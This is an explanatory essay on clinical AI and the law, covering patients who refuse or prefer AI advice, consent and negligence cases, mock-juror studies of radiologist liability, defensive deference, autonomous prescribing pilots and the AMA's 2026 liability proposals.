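Refusing AI is harder to accommodate than refusing a drug, because somebody has to read the scan unaided. If doctors lose practice at that, the patient may get a worse reading than patients got before AI. A right to refuse AI is therefore partly a right to a skilled doctor's time. It seems fair to honour it where such a doctor is available, provided the patient is told how much accuracy she may be giving up. A hospital that can no longer offer a competent unaided reading should tell patients.

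The opposite claim, that withholding a more accurate tool wrongs the patient, follows naturally from Bjerring and Busch's argument for deference. Both are convincing for factual questions on which the tool has a good record, but premature for most treatment decisions. A patient's access to a free chatbot doesn't make up for a doctor's refusal to use a proven tool, because people did badly with chatbots in the Oxford study.

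### A patient who wants the AI's plan

Suppose a 32-year-old woman with frequent migraines has asked a chatbot how to prevent them, and it recommends topiramate. Her doctor prefers propranolol. Both are standard preventives.

The doctor first asks the patient what she told the chatbot. She didn't mention that she hopes to become pregnant soon, and topiramate can cause birth defects. If the chatbot changes its recommendation when she adds this, the disagreement is over. The doctor could equally be the one missing a fact. Perhaps the patient told the chatbot about her asthma, which can make propranolol dangerous, but it isn't in her medical record.

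Now suppose the patient has no asthma, isn't planning a pregnancy and uses reliable contraception. The doctor prefers propranolol because topiramate can affect concentration, but the patient is more worried about the tiredness propranolol can cause. This is a disagreement about values, and informed consent deals with it fairly well. The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery* (2015) that doctors must tell patients about significant risks and reasonable alternatives. The doctor should therefore discuss topiramate whether or not a chatbot suggested it, and has a good reason to prescribe it if the patient still prefers it.

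If the patient does want to become pregnant and still insists on topiramate, the doctor can refuse to prescribe it. In *Burke* (2005), the Court of Appeal in England held that a patient can't require a doctor to provide treatment that the doctor considers clinically inappropriate, though the doctor should offer to arrange a second opinion. The patient can also refuse propranolol, so there may be no treatment that both accept.

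Consent law doesn't settle whether the AI or the doctor is right about the facts. Suppose an AI with an excellent record predicts that an unusual drug will work much better for a patient than either standard drug, and her doctor disagrees. In *McCulloch* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports their judgement. An AI's prediction, however accurate, is not a body of medical opinion. The doctor may not have to mention the drug, and if the patient learns of it from the AI, she still has to find a doctor willing to prescribe it.

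## Who is responsible when clinician and AI disagree, or when no clinician decides?

If a patient is harmed after a clinician and an AI disagreed, most people expect the clinician to be held responsible. In experiments, mock jurors blamed a radiologist more often for missing something the AI had found than for missing something it had also missed. This gives doctors a reason to accept advice they believe is wrong. When an AI acts without a clinician's approval, no clinician made the decision, and doctors, companies and lawmakers in the US are still arguing over who should be liable instead.

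### Four ways a disagreement can end

To win a negligence case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A wrong decision isn't a breach if a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision with the information available at the time.

Suppose a doctor and an AI give different answers and one of them is right:

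| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor followed it** | The patient usually does well, and nobody sues | The patient may come to harm. The doctor is the likeliest defendant, and her best defence is that the advice matched normal practice. The hospital or developer may share the blame |
| **The doctor overrode it** | The patient may come to harm. The doctor is the likeliest defendant, and the record shows that she rejected a correct answer | The patient usually does well, and nobody sues |

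The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that because the ordinary standard of care favours normal practice, the law protects doctors who reject unusual AI advice and penalises those who rely on it. In their example, an AI recommends an unusual dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. A doctor who gives the standard dose is fairly safe from liability even if the AI was right, because most of her colleagues would do the same. If she gives the unusual dose and it harms the patient, she has to explain why she trusted the software over normal practice.

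### How the standard could shift

That protection depends on what other doctors do. Some US courts compare a doctor with the normal practice of her profession, and others ask what a reasonable physician would do. Under the *Bolam* test, English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support her. As long as only a few hospitals have a particular AI, an expert witness can hardly testify that every careful doctor would have consulted it. Once most doctors use it and it has a good record, the patient's lawyer can ask why this doctor dismissed a warning that her colleagues would have acted on. In England, the doctors who rely on the AI could form a responsible body of opinion.

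Courts sometimes require a precaution before the medical profession adopts it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young woman a simple eye-pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. The decision was unusual, but a cheap and accurate AI check would invite the same reasoning. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau warned in 2019 that negligence law could eventually push doctors to rely too heavily on machines that outperform them.

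The shift would probably happen one question at a time, and sooner for finding a clot on a scan than for deciding how to treat it. In the meantime, a doctor could be held liable for either following or ignoring the AI, because experts might disagree about which choice was reckless.

### What mock jurors decided

There are few legal precedents on AI in fields such as radiology, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article about research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. The main experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to a summary by AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50.0% judged the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed it, and 72.9% did when the AI had flagged it. For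 the lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that radiologists could be worse off legally if they miss an abnormality the AI correctly found than if they miss one without using AI.

Some of this extra blame is reasonable, because an alert gives a radiologist reason to look again. But the jurors knew the bleed was there, and they saw none of the false alerts she had rightly rejected. When the researchers told jurors that half of the AI's alerts were false, the share who found her liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. That information helps a doctor only if many of the AI's alerts are false. If 95 of every 100 alerts were correct, telling the jury so would probably, and perhaps rightly, hurt her case.

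A follow-up study used the same hypothetical case as the earlier work, according to Penn State, to test whether a second look would protect a radiologist who missed the bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors blamed the radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% blamed the one who read it twice. The German screening software already prompts a second look, so radiologists there may have some of this protection. But jurors were rewarding visible care, which may not make the reading more accurate. A hospital could adopt double reading for its legal benefits and use a lot of radiologists' time without finding many more bleeds.

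Treatment decisions are harder for jurors to judge, because the AI may recommend something other than normal practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the chemotherapy example on a sample of US adults in March 2020. The standard dose was 900 mg and the unusual one was 4,500 mg. The patient always came to harm, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups.

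| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Following normal practice protected doctors less than Price and colleagues had expected. In 2020, Americans thought it more reasonable to give an unusual dose on the AI's advice than to give the standard dose against the AI's advice. By 2023, the difference was no longer significant. Every group judged the doctor most harshly when the AI recommended the standard dose and she gave an unusual one, departing from both the AI's advice and normal practice.

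Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. In the US, however, giving the dose the AI recommended raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose that was, but by only 0.42 in 2023. The two samples came from different survey companies, so the drop may not reflect a real change in opinion, but it doesn't support the prediction.

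The German doctors' answers matter because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. These 248 doctors were more lenient than the public, and they rated the unusual dose as highly as the standard one when the AI had recommended it. Trusting AI too much is therefore not limited to lay jurors. However, the doctors all came from four university hospitals and may be keener on new technology than a typical court expert.

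All these experiments simplify the law a good deal. Real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate, and most claims settle before a jury decides them. Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiate settlements by guessing what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes affect those cases too.

### Accepting advice you think is wrong

A doctor who expects more blame for overriding an AI than for following it may accept advice she believes is wrong. This is called defensive deference, although in the terms used earlier she is complying rather than deferring. It resembles other defensive medicine, such as ordering a test mainly to avoid a lawsuit.

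Suppose a doctor has considered everything, including the AI's record, and thinks treatment A has an 80% chance of being right for her patient and treatment B a 20% chance. The AI recommends B. She should choose A, but if A is wrong, she will have to explain why she rejected the AI's advice, whereas if she chooses B and it is wrong, she can say she followed the AI.

The brain-bleed experiment gives a rough idea of how strong this incentive is. If we treat the jurors' percentages as the chance of losing a lawsuit after a wrong decision, the clinician's risk is 72.9% when she overrode the AI and 50.0% when she agreed with it.

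- If she chooses A, her risk is 20% × 72.9%, or about 15%.
- If she chooses B, her risk is 80% × 50.0%, or 40%.

Even a doctor who cared only about lawsuits should therefore choose A. If *p* is her confidence that the AI is wrong, following it is legally safer only when 0.5*p* is less than 0.729(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is below about 59%. On these figures, defensive deference is a problem mainly for close calls, but these may be common. In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) expect most disagreements to concern advice that the clinician considers second-best but defensible.

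The incentive is much stronger when only one of the two mistakes is likely to lead to a lawsuit. If a radiologist wrongly rejects an alert for a brain bleed, the patient may die, but if she accepts a false alert, the patient has an unnecessary scan and probably never complains. Finding one bleed in every 20 extra scans might well be good medicine, but she would have the same legal reason to order the scan if the odds were one in 2,000. Bernstein told Bettelheim that more defensive medicine of this kind could raise costs and make patients anxious.

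Records can add to the pressure. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A patient's lawyer can then find a rejected alert years later, but may find no record of the radiologist's reasons, even if they were good.

Lawton and colleagues describe Shared CAIRE, a UK project that used simulated consultations to observe how doctors dealt with disagreement. Doctors in diabetes care and obstetrics saw actors playing patients, with help from a prototype that looked like an AI system but wasn't one. One doctor said, "I did feel slightly under pressure to make a decision to start insulin," and would have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes without the AI. Another said the AI "made me second guess myself quite a lot."

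These reactions contrast with an Alan Turing Institute survey, cited by Lawton and colleagues, in which 54% of 929 doctors felt confident ignoring AI recommendations they disagreed with. It is easier to feel confident about a disagreement in a questionnaire than with a patient waiting. But the reactions don't show that the doctors feared a lawsuit. Second-guessing yourself is also reasonable if the AI is usually right, so deferring is defensive only if the doctor still thinks the AI is wrong after reconsidering.

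Lawton and colleagues recommend that, until the law on faulty products changes, AI tools should give clinicians information such as risk estimates rather than recommendations. This would help with disagreements about values, but much less with liability. A doctor who ignores a displayed 15% risk of cancer may look as careless in court as one who ignores a recommendation to order a scan.

### Blame without control

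The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This person protects the system and the company that built it, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Lawton and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink", after the heat sinks that draw heat away from electronic parts.

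The clinicians in Shared CAIRE expected to play this part. Lawton and colleagues found that all the clinicians and patient actors agreed the clinician would be liable, whatever happened. When asked who would be responsible, several doctors just answered "Me". Lawton and colleagues think this is right under current UK law, because patients would struggle to apply the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers defective products, to AI. The EU has replaced the directive behind that act with one better suited to software, but the UK has left the EU. The foundation that paid for the project belongs to the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and so has an interest in spreading liability more widely.

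Bettelheim cites a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article in which Johns Hopkins researchers also found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Radiologists are divided. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

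Blaming the clinician is sometimes fair. For example, a radiologist might have the time and skill to check the region an alert marks, but dismiss the alert without looking. Blame is unfair when the clinician had no real chance to prevent the harm. Triage software might rank a patient as non-urgent, so that the doctor doesn't see him until hours later. Or a hospital might ask a doctor to approve 200 AI recommendations an hour, which gives her 18 seconds for each. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to override such systems, but this would not give her any more time.

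Contracts can also arrange in advance for doctors to take the blame when an AI system fails. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Doctors usually insist on the final say to defend their authority, but a contract that gives it to them can also protect the developer.

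### When no clinician decides

Neither an autonomous system nor a doctor who never saw the case can absorb the blame for others. Prescribing is the main test of what happens when no clinician decides. Utah is running a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, covering 192 drugs. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) would allow AI to qualify as a prescribing practitioner. As of mid-2026, the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

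In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians with the authority to prescribe. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Most (86%) used AI at work, but no more than about 5% supported letting AI issue new prescriptions, or refill high-risk drugs, without a clinician's approval. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for straightforward patients and 14% for medically complex ones.

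The survey's next questions were about a safeguard in which the AI stops and passes the case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This works only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 95% of the prescriptions it rates as 95% likely to be right should be right. Two thirds of the clinicians (67.4%) would not permit AI prescribing without such a safeguard. They rated a well-calibrated AI with the safeguard as safer than an AI that never passed cases on (3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5), and a poorly calibrated one with the safeguard as more dangerous (2.06).

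They also wanted different help depending on why the AI was unsure. If the evidence didn't clearly favour one treatment, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options. If the AI had seen too few similar patients, only 36.9% wanted that summary, and 46.9% wanted no recommendation at all. Preferring no recommendation in that case makes sense as protection against automation bias.

For liability, the clinicians read four stories in which an AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the AI acted without reporting its confidence. In the other two, it reported its confidence and passed the case to a clinician, who agreed with the prescription. The clinicians rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5.

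In all four stories, participants assigned more responsibility on average to organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) than to individuals. The gap was smallest when the AI had low confidence and flagged the prescription for review, but the clinician approved it anyway. Participants assigned the clinician slightly less responsibility (0.16 points) when the AI had high confidence.

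LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more liability when the AI discloses its uncertainty. Their stories can't quite establish this, because the AI's disclosure and the clinician's approval always appeared together, and people may simply hold a clinician responsible for what she signs. The average for "individuals" also included the patient, whom respondents blamed least, so it doesn't show how much they blamed the clinician. Most respondents worked in one university hospital system and were judging their own profession, so jurors might be much harder on clinicians.

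In their survey, LaRocco and colleagues argue that their safety conditions would remove much of what people normally mean by autonomy, since a system that stops whenever it is unsure and shows its reasoning for review is close to supervised decision support. They found only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing. In that 2025 trial, an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a dangerous complication of transplants, but a physician could veto the prescription.

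### The AMA's proposals

The AMA published two documents on these questions in October 2026. The first, published on 13 October, was a framework for agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reports that the framework includes four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensing. Its central principle is that AI should gain clinical authority only as evidence supports it.

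The second was a brief on liability, released on 29 October. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as building on the earlier guidance. The brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that use AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the reasoning is that physicians can't be the only safeguard for patients because they have no control over much of how AI is built and introduced. The brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*), which can oblige a hospital to pay for claims that arise from the vendor's own mistakes.

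In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Where a hospital, insurer or vendor requires a particular product, the AMA thinks that organisation should be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

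The AMA also wants physicians to keep the final decision, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with their taking less of the blame. The two demands are compatible if each party is responsible for what it controls. Bettelheim gives the AMA's example of an AI that uses incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, in a way the physician can't check, to make a plausible recommendation. It seems fair for the developer or hospital to be responsible for the bad data. But if the physician could see that the diagnosis was out of date, she should be responsible for accepting the recommendation.

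### What each rule would encourage

Liability rules affect behaviour before anyone goes to court, so they can be compared by what they would lead clinicians and companies to do.

| Rule | Clinician's incentive | Developer's or hospital's incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clinician is liable | Follow the AI when overrides attract more blame, or avoid using it | Keep a clinician in the loop to take the blame |
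| Shared liability | Less pressure in either direction | Fix the faults they control, and dispute their share |
| A shield for clinicians who use AI as intended | Follow the AI | Improve the AI, if they must pay instead |
| The developer is liable for autonomous acts | None while the AI acts alone | Improve the AI, or pass difficult cases to clinicians |
| Staged autonomy | Override honestly, if overrides count as evidence and bring no penalty | Collect good evidence, but discourage overrides that would delay the next stage |

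The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, supports **clinician liability**. In Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA says that the federation's principles would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. Glenn Cohen, one of the scholars who gave the chemotherapy example, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. Sole liability gives doctors a reason to check the AI's work, but it gives no such reason to the people who can fix the software. And one of LaRocco's respondents would never use AI if clinicians bore any responsibility for its mistakes.

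**Shared liability** suits most disagreements better. In the version Lawton and colleagues call "clinician responsibility plus", the clinician is still responsible for her decision, and the companies and hospitals that design, build and introduce the system are responsible for theirs. Dividing liability this way in court would be slower and more expensive, especially when nobody can tell why the AI gave its answer.

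The AMA's **liability shield** could make defensive deference worse. It would cover a doctor who uses the AI as intended and follows bad advice. If she rejects good advice, the AI product hasn't injured anyone, so the shield would probably not apply. In the earlier calculation, her risk from following the AI would fall from 40% to almost nothing, while her risk from overriding it would stay at 15%. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would then choose treatment B, which she thinks is probably wrong. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting reasonable overrides too, if the doctor recorded her reasons.

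**Developer liability** is the natural rule for acts that no clinician approved. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. But if liability moves to the clinician whenever the AI asks her to review a case, the developer can protect itself by sending her every difficult case. That is a good reason not to let AI companies set the confidence level that triggers a review, which only 5.3% of LaRocco's respondents wanted them to do.

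Strict rules for developers could also keep a safer system out of use. Suppose, using invented figures, that an autonomous system seriously harms 50 patients out of 100,000, where doctors would have harmed 100. If the developer has to compensate all 50, but only ten of the 100 patients harmed by doctors would have sued and proved negligence, the developer pays five times as much in damages for a system that causes half the harm. Patients would gain from the better compensation but lose if the cost kept the system off the market. One answer is to compensate patients on the same terms whether a doctor or an AI harmed them.

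**Staged autonomy** depends on how much evidence each stage requires. When Utah's pilot began in January 2026, the plan was for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI acted alone. That is enough to expose a bad system, but not to prove that a system is very safe. If reviewers find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000. They would need about 30,000 renewals without a serious error to be similarly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

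The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, proposes a more permissive version in a model bill for state legislatures. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the bill would license companies to provide care through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a human supervising each case. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa this year.

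The bill has one advantage for patients. It recognises a provider–patient relationship between them and the AI service, which should make it easier to establish that the company owed them a duty of care. But the automatic licence would let a company start treating patients before anyone outside the company had examined the evidence.

The AMA objects to licensing AI as a physician, and its answer in the title of *Who can be licensed as a physician?* is "Not AI". A resolution put before the AMA in March 2026 also proposed model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing. But if physicians must always stay in charge, AI's authority will remain limited however good the evidence becomes.

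Any scheme that grants AI autonomy in stages also needs a way to withdraw it. LaRocco and colleagues point out that agents can change after release, while regulators rely on documents that describe the system as the developer tested it. When an autonomous system's model is updated, keeping its autonomy should depend on evidence that the new model is at least as good as the old one. Clinicians' overrides could provide an early warning if it isn't, but only if clinicians can disagree with the AI without adding to their own legal risk.
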